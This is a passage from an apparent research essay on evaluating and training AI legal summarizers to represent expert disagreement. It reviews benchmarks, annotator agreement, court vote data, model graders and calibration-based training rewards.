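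In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reported 11 studies in which people received advice before predicting events such as the results of sports games. Participants often gave better ratings to advisers who sounded confident, but they did not inherently dislike advice that was itself uncertain, such as an estimate of a team's chances. An adviser could therefore confidently report that the outcome was in doubt, which may reassure developers who fear that people will prefer an assistant that sounds decisive.

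None of these experiments used a contested statute, and predicting a game is very different from deciding whether to sue. Still, they support writing a summary that is firm about what is settled and specific about the rest. For CK, that means beginning with "You can demand an explanation" and then telling her that a court or regulator may limit the details. If the summary began with "The law in this area is complex and evolving", she might give up before reaching the sentence about her right.

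## Testing summaries against expert disagreement

A developer who follows this advice still has to check whether the summaries describe disagreement accurately. The usual tests can't measure this because they compare each summary with a single reference text, or each answer with a single answer key.

### One reference summary, one right answer

*A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (Akter, Çano and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 120 papers and the datasets they used. BillSum, used in 14 of the papers, pairs about 23,000 US federal and California bills with human-written summaries. EUR-Lex-Sum does the same for European Union laws in 24 languages. Multi-LexSum has up to three summaries of each civil rights lawsuit, but they differ in length, not in legal interpretation.

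The most common score, ROUGE, counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with its reference. Suppose the 2005 reference for the fee provision in *Murphy* is "Courts disagree about whether parents can recover expert fees." The false summary "Courts agree that parents can recover expert fees" shares six of its eight words with the reference and scores 0.71 on the single-word version of ROUGE, where 1 is a perfect match. The accurate summary "Judges are split over reimbursing families for specialists" shares no words with the reference and scores 0. BERTScore, which uses a language model to match words with similar meanings, would give the accurate summary more credit. But neither score can reward a summary for including a reading that is missing from the reference.

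Some benchmarks from 2026 still depend on one right answer. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does so deliberately. It has 6,149 questions about the law of China, California and Germany, such as whether a 16-year-old's purchase of an online membership is valid. The researchers kept only questions with exactly one legally defensible answer. Three AI models then had to agree on the answer before two legally trained reviewers checked it. This is a sensible way to test legal knowledge, but it excludes contested questions. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored above 98% when the question named a single jurisdiction, and those scores don't measure how the models handle a dispute.

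*LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closer. Half of the benchmark is 861 exam questions with reference answers. The other half is 138 issues from 56 Chinese judgments, and a model has to argue each issue twice, once for the court's position and once against it. A model that can write only the winning argument will do badly. But graders score each argument separately, for relevant citations, compliance with the instructions and valid reasoning. The scores don't measure how much support each side has among lawyers.

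### When lawyers grade the summaries

Having lawyers grade summaries removes the need for a reference summary only if the lawyers agree on what counts as a mistake. Steffes, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation*, using rulings of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The court often publishes a judgment with "guiding principles" that state its main points. The researchers used software to produce two versions of these principles for each of 100 judgments. One came from LeoLM, a language model, with a deliberate coding error that sometimes made it repeat itself. The other came from LexRank, an older program that copies whole sentences from the judgment.

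Three reviewers from a pool of five legal professionals graded each version. Their agreement on whether the legal reasoning was free of errors was 0.28 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They found an error in 158 of 600 gradings. These figures imply that when one reviewer found an error in a summary, a second had slightly less than an even chance of finding one too.

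The reviewers mostly blamed their disagreements on imprecise wording, which left each of them to interpret a sentence before judging whether it was correct. Many of the court judgments also dealt with specialized areas that some reviewers knew better than others. Even LexRank's summaries, which consisted of sentences copied from the judgments, drew a considerable share of the complaints, perhaps because sentences that were correct in their original context became misleading when placed side by side.

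*Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in summaries of meetings. A summary can have two plausible meanings, one faithful to the source and one not, so even skilled, careful graders will disagree. For example, a legal summary might say, "Parents who win can recover their costs." A grader who reads "costs" as the technical term for certain court expenses may accept this, while one who reads it as everything the parents spent will mark it wrong. Koupaee and colleagues would identify such summaries before grading and set them aside. A legal tester should send them back for rewriting, because readers will disagree about them too.

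Overall agreement figures can hide this. Pairs of German reviewers had overall kappas between 0.65 and 0.77 across their seven grading questions, but one of those questions was whether the text was intelligible, and the answer was yes in 591 of 600 gradings. A test report should therefore give agreement separately for each question.

Steffes and colleagues then compared three systems on 60 new judgments, scoring each summary by the majority view of three reviewers. The reasoning was scored as correct in 85% of LexRank's summaries and in 82% and 80% of those from two language models. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is three judgments, which is too small to justify choosing one system over another when reviewers disagree this much.

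### What existing disagreement data record

To test a summary of a contested text, a developer needs to know how experts disagree about it, but many legal datasets no longer contain that information. For *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), annotators labeled the types of argument in court decisions. They agreed more about historical and purpose-based arguments than about linguistic ones, and a senior expert settled every disagreement with one final label. According to the paper, many studies in the field use only one annotator or do not report agreement. For *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), four law students labeled paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions. They discussed the paragraphs they disagreed about most and replaced their original labels for each with the one they reached together.

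In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) recorded expert disagreement over 1,015 pairs, each consisting of a passage from a French court decision and an article of the Civil Code. Two legal experts judged whether the court had applied the article without naming it. They disagreed on 339 pairs (33%), and a third expert decided those. The sample is harder than ordinary legal text because it contains only pairs that OpenAI's o3 model had already classified as matches.

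Two-thirds of the best system's false positives, where it answered yes and the official answer was no, were on disputed pairs. In every disputed pair, one of the first two experts had also answered yes, so most of the false positives matched a trained lawyer's view. The concentration is moderate, since disputed pairs made up 56% of all pairs with an official no, but it appeared in all ten models that Floro and colleagues examined.

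These experts disagreed about whether a court had used a rule, which is different from disagreeing about what the rule means. Other datasets have a similar limit. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), two experts marked the facts that explained the outcome of 40 human rights cases. One marked an average of 485 words per allegation and the other 373, so the data record different views of which facts mattered. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) explains why experts disagreed on 26 of a sample of 100 questions about apps. Only 3 of those disagreements came from different interpretations of the policy. In 11, the experts had understood the question differently, as will happen in any test with vague questions. For instance, "who can contact me through the app" could be about the app's features or about who collects the user's data.

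Two studies of privacy policies record competing readings. In *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*, Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues asked privacy experts, graduate students in law and public policy, and online workers nine questions about the same policies. The groups agreed on the meaning of some statements about collecting and deleting data but disagreed on others, especially about sharing data. The experts also disagreed among themselves. In *Privacy Policy Indeterminacy*, Bradley studied court-appointed experts who had to decide whether a company could lawfully transfer its customers' data, for example in a liquidation. Even these experts disagreed about what fairly standard provisions meant.

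The most systematic data are about insurance contracts and come mostly from laypeople. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, recruited 1,380 Americans to judge claims in 138 short scenarios. In one, a policy covers "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph", and a strong wind drives waves from a lake into Tom's house. People can disagree about whether the damage came "from" the wind. Participants also estimated what percentage of others would give the same answer as they did. In the scenarios the researchers designed to be controversial, these estimates were about 15 percentage points too high on average.

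Judges as well as laypeople show this false consensus bias. In *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson had earlier given both groups insurance disputes of a kind that had divided courts. Both misjudged how far others would agree with them. Farnsworth's law students gave less partisan answers when asked about other readers, but one expert's estimate of the split may still be wrong. A tester should therefore ask many experts for their own readings and count the answers.

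The data best suited to testing a summarizer come from *Traditional and Computational Canons* (Martínez, 2025), in which 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 other people interpreted the disputed words in 180 real cases. In each case, a judge had claimed to follow the plain meaning and preferred one interpretive rule of thumb to another. Typically, about three-quarters of participants chose the same reading, and courts had chosen that reading in about four cases out of five. The data are public, so a developer can see how lawyers divided over each dispute. But participants compared only the results of two rival rules, so a third reading that neither rule supports would not appear in the data.

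### Judges' votes in Strasbourg

Court votes provide evidence of expert disagreement without a survey. The European Court of Human Rights publishes how many judges voted each way on every article that a government allegedly violated. Xu and colleagues extracted these votes from about 11,000 cases. Only around 7% of the 17,604 case-article pairs had a split vote, and just one judge dissented in roughly 60% of the split seven-judge votes.

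The researchers trained a version of LegalBERT, a small language model from 2020, to read the facts of a case and predict whether the court would find a violation. The training cases dated from 2001 to 2016, and the test contained 1,575 later pairs, of which 112 were split. They compared the original model with two alternatives. One applied temperature scaling, which makes confident predictions less extreme, and the other was trained on the judges' vote shares instead of the final rulings.

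The table gives the results on a scale where 100 is the worst possible score. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares the model's confidence with its accuracy, and DistCE compares its probabilities with the judges' votes.

| Version | ECE, all pairs | DistCE, all pairs | DistCE, unanimous | DistCE, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.75 | 26.23 | 25.10 | 41.03 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.99 | 36.60 | 37.23 | 28.28 |
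| Trained on vote shares | 22.32 | 25.84 | 24.70 | 40.72 |

Temperature scaling nearly solved the problem as measured by ECE, but it moved the model further from the judges overall. It divided the model's raw scores by 5.5, which turns a 95% prediction into one of about 63%. If all seven judges found a violation, the original prediction is off by 5 points and the scaled one by 37. Unanimous pairs made up 93% of the test, so they dominated the average.

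Temperature scaling improved DistCE on split votes, but Xu and colleagues don't regard this as better calibration to the judges. The scaling pushed predictions toward 50–50, which can never be off by more than 50 points. The model had not learned which cases would divide the court, as a separate measure of difficulty confirmed. Split cases were harder for the model than unanimous ones, but among split cases, difficulty barely correlated with how evenly the judges divided.

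Training on vote shares improved overall DistCE by only 0.39 points and made the model somewhat less accurate. One likely reason is that a unanimous vote share is the same as an ordinary label, so the training data changed in only a small minority of cases. The study did not test large language models, which may do better.

### Why a vote is a noisy sign of a reading

Judges vote on results, and they can reach the same result by different readings. Suppose seven judges consider whether a government violated an article that has a broad reading and a narrow one. Three find a violation because they accept the broad reading. Two accept the narrow reading but think the government's conduct was bad enough to violate it anyway. The last two also accept the narrow reading and find no violation. The vote is 5 to 2 for the applicant, but the judges favor the narrow reading 4 to 3. A summary that weighted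 the readings by the vote would wrongly put the broad reading first.

Xu and colleagues also found signs that the Strasbourg votes depend on more than the law's wording. Judges were more divided when the government came from a country with a strong democratic reputation, and when the applicant belonged to a vulnerable group. The evidence on vulnerable applicants is weaker than reported, because the published test statistic (−1.89) normally corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, not 0.006. Judges were slightly less divided in cases the Court had selected as legally important, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The researchers suggest that the Court prefers to select cases on which its judges agreed.

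The 500 split decisions that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used have the same limit. Votes can help a tester find contested texts, but the tester must then read the opinions to learn how each judge interpreted the text.

### Can models replace the panel?

Surveying experts is expensive, so a developer may want to ask models instead how people would read a text. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this approach with the 138 insurance scenarios and the human answers to them. They presented every scenario in nine formats to GPT-4 and 14 openly available models, including GPT-2 and several versions of Llama 3. Some formats reversed "yes or no", some asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and some offered options A and B.

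A reliable model would give the same verdict in every format, since the format doesn't change the insurance policy. Of 2,070 combinations of a model and a scenario, only 9 produced the same verdict in all nine formats. GPT-4 was the most consistent, but its verdicts were unanimous for only 5 of its 138 scenarios. Some formats were confusing, such as one that asked whether the model disagreed that John was *not* covered. After Purushothama and colleagues removed the four most troublesome formats, the verdicts were still unanimous for only a third of the items. In the plain yes-or-no format, three models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios.

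GPT-4 also came closest to the human answers. In its best format, its probabilities explained 60% of the variation (R²) in how many people thought a claim was covered. They predicted the majority's answer 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered". The 83% is generous, because the researchers used the human answers to set the cutoff between yes and no. Individual errors could be large. In one scenario, Belinda's policy covered a sudden flow of water "from an internal source", and her bathtub cracked and leaked paint. GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of people thought the claim was covered.

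GPT-4 dates from 2023, and most of the other models had little training beyond following instructions, so current systems may be steadier. Martínez got more encouraging results when he asked leading models to predict the majority's reading in his 180 cases. They did about as well as the judges had. But a summary that reports weights has to distinguish a reading that 55% of people prefer from one that 90% prefer, which is harder than predicting the majority's reading. Models can help choose texts for a test, much as DELTA uses simulated raters to compare rules, but the expert weights should come from people.

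### A test protocol

The protocol proposed here uses three kinds of text, because each exposes a different mistake.

| Kind of text | Example | A good summary | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | A new duty of "reasonable" safety testing | Reports the readings and who holds them | States one reading as the law |
| Settled | The fee provision in *Murphy* today | States the binding reading | Reports a dispute that has ended |
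| Recently settled | The right to an explanation under the GDPR | States the new rule, with its date | Presents the old debate as open |

Fifty contested texts and fifty uncontested ones would be a reasonable start. The tester should report results for each kind separately. If the test had the same mix as the Strasbourg votes, a system that never mentioned disagreement would be right 93% of the time. Some of the contested texts should come from disputes that arose after the model's training ended, since the model may have memorized the commentary on famous cases.

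For each contested text, at least 20 lawyers should work independently from the same set of sources. They should include textualists, who usually start from the wording, purposivists, who give more weight to purpose, and practitioners who follow neither school strictly. The mix affects the result. If 80% of textualists and 30% of purposivists favor a narrow reading, 55% of a panel with equal numbers of each will favor it, compared with 70% of a panel with four textualists for every purposivist. The tester should publish the panel's composition and the results for each group.

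Each lawyer should first write the best reading in their own words, then name any others they consider defensible, or say that the text does not answer the question. Starting with a list of options would hide any reading the tester had missed. The lawyers should also say which side they would like to win, so the tester can check whether preferences explain their disagreement. A second team should then merge answers that would lead to the same result in every realistic case. Nobody should replace the individual answers with a consensus label.

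The panel's weights do not apply to settled texts, where the summary should state the binding reading even if most of the panel thinks the court was wrong.

### Scoring a summary

Suppose 20 lawyers consider what "reasonable" safety testing means. Eleven say it means the industry's custom, seven say it means any test whose benefits exceed its costs, and two say it means the best test available, so the expert weights are 55%, 35% and 10%. A model writes in its summary that most lawyers favor industry custom and some favor weighing costs and benefits, but it omits the third reading.

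To compare that wording with the experts' views, the tester must express it as numbers. One way is to show the summary to a group of readers, ask them what share of lawyers holds each reading, and average their answers. This measures what the summary conveys, including any false impression from giving two readings equal space. Suppose the averages are 80%, 20% and 0%.

The first score, *weighted recall*, adds up the expert weights of the readings the summary includes. Here it is 0.55 + 0.35, or 0.90. An unweighted count would give two out of three whether the summary omitted the reading with 10% support or the one with 55%.

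The second score, DistCE, compares the two sets of weights:

½ × (|0.80 − 0.55| + |0.20 − 0.35| + |0 − 0.10|) = ½ × 0.50 = 0.25

The summary covered nearly all the support but made the leading reading look much more dominant than it is. Comparing it with other possible summaries shows that neither score is enough alone.

| Summary | Weights conveyed | Weighted recall | DistCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 80 / 20 / 0 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
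| States only the leading reading | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Lists all three as equals | 33 / 33 / 33 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Matches the experts | 55 / 35 / 10 | 1.00 | 0 |

Listing the readings as equals gives perfect recall and a slightly better DistCE than the example, even though two lawyers hold one reading and eleven hold another. The tester should therefore also check whether the summary ranks the readings by how many lawyers hold them.

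The difference between 0.25 and 0.23 is meaningless with a panel this small. If two panels of 20 came from the same population of lawyers, their answers would typically differ by a DistCE of about 0.16, or about 0.07 with 100 lawyers on each panel. A developer who can't afford 100 lawyers per text can still compare two systems by averaging their scores over all 50 contested texts.

A separate score should measure invented readings, as the share of the summary's readings that no expert gave and no source supports. The example has no invented readings. If a published opinion supports a reading that the panel missed, the tester should add it to the list. On settled texts, the equivalent score is how often the summary reports a dispute that does not exist.

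The last score is attribution, the share of readings for which the summary correctly states who holds the reading, where and when. CrossLex shows why attribution must be scored separately from recall. When the options were complete sets of conclusions for China, California and Germany, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct set 99% of the time. When it had to match each conclusion to its jurisdiction, it got all three right 41% of the time, compared with 87% for Claude Opus 4.8. A summary with the same fault could include every reading and still lead a family in Chicago to think that New York's rule applies to them.

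### Models as graders

A test with 150 texts and several systems produces too many summaries for lawyers to grade each time the developer changes a prompt. Language models can grade them cheaply, but are least reliable where a question has no single answer. Han and colleagues compared a GPT-5.5 grader's scores with human scores. The correlation was 0.91 on exam answers, which the grader could check against a reference, but only 0.31 on arguments about real cases.

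Part of that gap comes from the human grading. The two lawyers who graded the case arguments agreed only moderately, with weighted kappas of 0.56 to 0.68, and they graded answers to just 10 prompts. But the automatic scores had problems too. The grader gave the strongest GPT-5.5 setup 93 out of 100 and a Gemini 3 Flash setup 73, while the lawyers gave them 78 and 85. The grader was not told which model had written an answer, but it may still have given higher scores to answers in a style like its own. The grading instructions also affected the scores, with three versions producing averages of 77, 56 and 71 on the same 200 answers.

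When Han and colleagues averaged the case scores for each model, the correlation with the lawyers' judgments rose to 0.70. A developer could therefore use such a grader to shortlist systems, but not to decide whether an individual summary is fit to publish.

Graders should do better with narrow questions than with rating a summary's balance from 1 to 10. Given one reading from the expert list, a grader can quote the sentence in the summary that states it, or report that there is none. It can then check the court the summary names against the record. Each question should go to models from at least two developers, in more than one format. Lawyers should grade a random sample of the same summaries so that the developer knows the grader's error rate for each score.

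Koupaee and colleagues noticed that models often miss an error in a fluent summary but can explain it once told that the summary is unfaithful. They therefore assign half of a group of models to argue that the summary is faithful and half to argue that it is not, let them debate, and have other models judge any remaining disagreement. This method found more errors than simpler ones. If the models still disagree after debating, the summary may be ambiguous, and a person should read it. The method has not yet been shown to work on legal texts.

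No public benchmark appears to combine summaries of contested legal texts with expert weights for each reading. The quickest way to build one may be to start from Martínez's public data, which show how lawyers split on 180 real disputes. Someone would have to write or generate summaries of the provisions, ask lawyers for readings beyond the original two, and record which courts hold each reading and when they adopted it.

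## Training models to keep the disagreement

With such a benchmark, a developer could measure how often a model omits a reading and try to train it to stop. Little of the evidence on such training comes from law. Xu and colleagues trained a small model on judges' votes and saw almost no improvement, and He and colleagues worked with rules for a chatbot instead of statutes. Most other experiments have used trivia, medical diagnoses, database queries or moral questions, so their results may not carry over to legal summaries.

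### Why ordinary training favors one answer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute ambiguity collapse partly to how developers train models. Training usually includes an imitation stage, in which the model learns to reproduce example texts. Suppose a developer has 100 statutes that each split lawyers 70–30, and one example summary per statute. If every example states the leading reading, the model fits the examples best by giving that reading a probability of 100%.

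Choosing a lawyer at random to write each example would only partly solve this. About 70% of the summaries would state the leading reading and 30% the other, and the model would learn to reproduce that split. Each summary would still give only one reading, so about three readers in ten would get the minority reading and none would learn that there was a dispute. The examples therefore have to describe the disagreement.

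Models may also learn to describe the disagreement in words more easily than to spread probability over the competing readings. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) argues that models have more trouble learning to spread probability over several possible next words than to concentrate it on one, partly because a spread takes more of the model's capacity to store. A model that writes "appeals courts disagree about expert fees" can give every word a probability close to 1.

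Developers also ask people to compare pairs of responses, and train a *reward model* to predict which one people will prefer. The reward model then scores the language model's output during further training. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined the preference data behind one public reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the responses that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. This difference is small, but the reward model was strongly biased against hedges. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, while statements with hedges such as "I think it's" scored −1.86.

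Newer reward models have the same fault. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including the one from the 2024 study and the top model in a current ranking. All five scored wrong answers stated flatly above wrong answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer had that hedge, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

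These tests used hedges about the speaker's own certainty. A reward model might treat "appeals courts disagree" as a plain statement and not penalize it. A developer can check this before relying on a reward model by having it score pairs of summaries that differ only in whether they report a dispute. Half the pairs should concern contested texts and half settled ones.

For mathematics and programming, developers often use a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model trained this way must predict which reading of a provision will prevail, and the leading reading prevails 70% of the time. Naming that reading earns 0.7 on average, whether the model calls it certain or doubtful. Replying only that courts disagree earns 0, because the answer key contains just the winning reading. This reward therefore gives the model no incentive to report doubt and discourages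 it from answering with the disagreement alone.

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same foundations. They asked both kinds to predict what share of people would label a post as hateful or emotional, or prefer one chatbot reply to another. On items that had strongly divided people, the R1 model came closer to the real split than its chat counterpart in only 9 of 50 matched comparisons. Making the R1 models reason for longer rarely helped.

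Ni and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on 40 items where the full-size R1 and its chat counterpart disagreed. In 85% of cases, R1 focused on the labeling instructions and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model considered people's different backgrounds. A model that reasoned similarly about law would overlook Justice Breyer's reading in *Murphy*. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the smaller R1 models learned by imitating the large one's output.

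### Training on how people divide

The most direct remedy is to train a model to predict how people's judgments divide. Ni and colleagues trained ModernBERT and DeBERTa-V3, two language models far smaller than a chatbot, to predict the share *p* of people who gave each item a positive label. The loss was the squared difference between *p* and the model's prediction. If 55% of lawyers favored a reading and the model predicted 80%, the loss would be 0.25², or about 0.06.

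On the items that strongly divided people, ModernBERT's predictions were off by 0.09 to 0.25 on average, depending on the task. It beat the best chatbot result on four of the five tasks, even though some of the chatbots were more than a thousand times its size. But on all of these items, between a third and a half of people were in the minority, so a program that always answered "50%" would never have been off by more than 0.17. The chatbots' best results, from 0.16 to 0.18, were not much better than that, and ModernBERT may have gained some of its advantage by keeping its predictions close to 50%.

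The results on randomly chosen items are more convincing, because most people agreed on many of them and a constant guess of 50% would often have been far off. DeBERTa-V3 beat the best chatbot result on these items in four of the five tasks.

Legal data are much scarcer. Few of the votes that Xu and colleagues used were split, and Martínez's data cover only 180 disputes, whereas the small models in Ni and colleagues' study needed thousands of items. A developer would probably need to collect several thousand provisions, a larger share of them contested, and record each lawyer's reading separately.

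Five lawyers per provision might be enough for training, though not for testing. If lawyers overall split 70–30 on a provision, a random group of five will be unanimous about 17% of the time, and the provision will look settled. These errors tend to average out over thousands of training items, but they would badly distort the score for a single summary.

A model trained this way produces percentages rather than summaries, so it would be most useful as a separate tool for estimating how lawyers divide. The summarizer's working notes would then include a figure that doesn't depend on its own assessment of the arguments.

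### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, kept the right-or-wrong reward but made it depend on confidence as well. Their model reasons about a question, answers it, analyzes its own uncertainty and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

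Suppose a reading prevails 70% of the time. If the model reports 70%, its expected loss is 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. If it reports 100%, its loss is 0 when the reading prevails and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.30.

| What the model reports | Chance of being right | Expected Brier loss | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading reading, 100% confidence | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
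| Leading reading, 70% confidence | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Leading reading, 50% confidence | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Other reading, 30% confidence | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

When the stated confidence equals the true chance *p*, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Because this rises with *p*, the model does best by picking the more likely reading and stating its true chance. Damani and colleagues prove that this holds for any question.

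The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier loss. With the Brier loss alone, a model could get a perfect loss of 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Some other scoring rules can favor deliberate wrong answers even when the correctness reward is included. Under the logarithmic rule, a model with an even chance of being right would expect a reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so it could do better by giving an answer sure to be wrong, with 0% confidence, for a reward of 0.

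Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 trivia questions. Each question came with paragraphs from which the researchers had sometimes removed the evidence needed to answer it. Compared with right-or-wrong training, the new reward cut expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, so confidence and accuracy still differed by about 21 points.

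The loss of accuracy can be larger. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the method on three models with mathematics problems, and accuracy was 0.6, 2.0 and 7.4 percentage points lower than with right-or-wrong training. It then also had the models state their confidence in their reasoning, and penalized high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. This reduced the losses to between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Calibration error on unfamiliar subjects was still 0.16 to 0.19, so a model that learned calibration from mathematics would need separate testing on statutes.

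For contested texts, the harder problem is deciding what counts as "correct". One option is to use court rulings the model has not seen, which trains it to forecast rulings. Another is to draw one lawyer's reading at random each time the provision comes up in training. The model then scores best when its confidence in a reading matches the share of lawyers who hold it. The majority's reading would be a poor answer key, as it is in testing, because it rewards full confidence even where lawyers are closely divided.

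Even with a good answer key, this reward trains a model to give one reading and a probability. A family told "70% likely that parents must pay" learns that the answer is uncertain, but not that an appeals court has ruled the other way, or which court.

### Scoring what readers conclude

A summary can contain accurate figures and still mislead. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) proposed judging a long text by the forecasts readers make after reading it. The model writes a passage, a reader uses it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question, and a proper scoring rule compares those probabilities with the correct answer. The text is *linguistically calibrated* for that reader if it leads to calibrated forecasts. Developers can use the score as a training reward.

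This would suit legal summaries because it takes account of wording, order and length as well as explicit percentages. Recall the 20 lawyers who divided 55%, 35% and 10% over "reasonable" safety testing. Readers of the example summary thought the shares were 80%, 20% and 0%. If the scoring rule compares readers' estimates with the reading of a randomly chosen lawyer, the extra Brier loss is the sum of the squared differences:

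0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.095

A summary that stated only the leading reading, and so led readers to think all lawyers held it, would lose 0.335. One that led readers to think the three readings had equal support would lose about 0.10. Training would therefore discourage omitting the dispute more strongly than exaggerating it or treating its sides as equal.

Training requires many thousands of drafts, so in practice another model would have to stand in for the reader. The summarizer could then learn phrases that this model interprets correctly but people misread. For example, people underestimate the probability that the climate panel means by "very likely", but a model that had memorized the panel's definition would not. The developer should regularly show a sample of drafts to people and compare their estimates with the model's.

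The reward would also miss some errors, since a summary could give readers the right percentages while attributing the Second Circuit's reading to the Seventh. Forecast questions about particular places, such as "Would a family in Chicago recover the expert's fee?", would catch that.

### Rewarding several readings

In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues coined the term *Overton pluralism* for the goal of presenting several defensible views in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society finds acceptable at a given time. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained models to present several views without a special prompt.

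The researchers started from a collection of social situations with machine-written perspectives that people had reviewed, and made sure each situation had at least five distinct perspectives. During training, the model listed perspectives and then summarized them. A program matched each listed perspective to at most one in the reference set. The main reward was the share of reference perspectives the model covered, and a smaller reward was the share of its own perspectives that differed from each other.

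The smaller reward was important because without it, the model padded its list to raise coverage and its responses kept getting longer. When Fu and colleagues made the two rewards equal, the model covered much less. On situations with five reference perspectives, its score fell from 54.6 to 43.7 out of 100.

Neither reward penalizes the model for inventing a perspective that nobody holds, because the addition leaves coverage unchanged and the list just as varied. That may be tolerable for moral questions, where a new perspective can be worth considering, but a legal summary would then report a dispute that does not exist. Social acceptability is also the wrong standard for law, since scholars can keep defending a reading after a court with authority has rejected it. The reference set should therefore contain only readings that have passed the admission rules for sources, text, results and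 authority.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained models to give three answers with a confidence for each. One test was medical diagnosis from a short list of symptoms, where several diagnoses could be correct. One reward counted the correct answers, and a second also subtracted the average Brier loss on the three confidences. The model trained with the first reward averaged 0.79 correct diagnoses per set of three. A model trained to give one answer averaged 0.67 when prompted for three, and 0.62 when the researchers ran it three times.

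The model that produced the broader list got its first diagnosis right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the model trained to give one answer. A legal summarizer trained the same way could name more readings but put the wrong one first, so it would need a separate reward for ranking readings by authority.

The model's confidences also tended to add up to 100% on difficult trivia questions, even though its three answers together included the right one less than 30% of the time. A legal summarizer that did the same would leave no room for a reading it had missed, or for the possibility that the text does not answer the question. The training format should include "another reading or none" as an option. It should also let the number of readings vary, because a model that must always produce three will have to invent some when the text supports fewer.

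### Training on ambiguous and clear questions together

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, taught a model when and how to give several answers. In one of their examples, a user requests "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget could limit both kinds of film or only the thrillers. Courts face a similar problem when a phrase follows a list. In *Facebook v. Duguid*, the Supreme Court had to decide whether a phrase about number generators applied to one verb or two.

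The reward depends on how many correct answers the question has. If there are several, the reward is *recall*, the share of them that the model gives. If there is only one, the reward is *precision*, the share of the model's answers that are correct. On a question with one correct answer, giving only that answer scores 1, and adding a false alternative lowers the score to ½. On a question with two correct answers, giving one scores ½ and giving both scores 1.

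A response that adds a false third answer to the two correct ones still receives a reward of 1, because recall does not penalize false answers. A legal version could use the F1 score, which combines recall and precision and would reduce the reward here to 0.8.

Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B, a small model, on questions about short passages and, separately, on requests for database queries. On ambiguous questions about passages, the trained model found every correct answer 61% of the time, compared with 46% with prompting alone. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, the model did so 20% of the time because it had learned to commit to one answer, even though the researchers had reduced the proportion of clear questions in the data.

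The results on clear questions depended on how accurately the reward measured correctness. For database queries, a program ran each query and compared the results, and precision rose from 19% to 75%. For questions about passages, the program only counted shared words. Precision barely changed, at 41%, so the model kept giving alternative answers to questions that had only one.

Legal readings resemble the passages more than the queries, since two lawyers can state the same reading in completely different words. But a developer could adapt part of the database method by testing each reading on concrete cases. For every provision in the training set, lawyers would write perhaps ten cases and record the result under each admitted reading. A program would then treat two statements as the same reading if they gave the same result in every case. The developer would still need a reliable way to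 apply a stated reading to a case, and nobody has shown that a model can do this well enough for its results to be used as a reward.

### Prompts, merged drafts and a second model

Training is expensive, and many organizations that summarize law can't change the model they use, so the obvious alternative is prompting. The table compares training a model with prompting the same model and prompting a much larger one. "Coverage" is the percentage of ambiguous questions for which the model found every correct answer.

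| Test | Same model, prompted | Larger model, prompted | Trained model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, coverage | 46% | 50% | 61% | Saparina and Lapata |
| Database queries, coverage | 4% | 18% | 74% | Saparina and Lapata |
| Queries from a new collection, coverage | 9% | 38% | 49% | Saparina and Lapata |
| Moral perspectives, score out of 100 | 27 | 39 | 47 | Fu and colleagues |
| New social and political questions, score out of 1 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.43 | Fu and colleagues |

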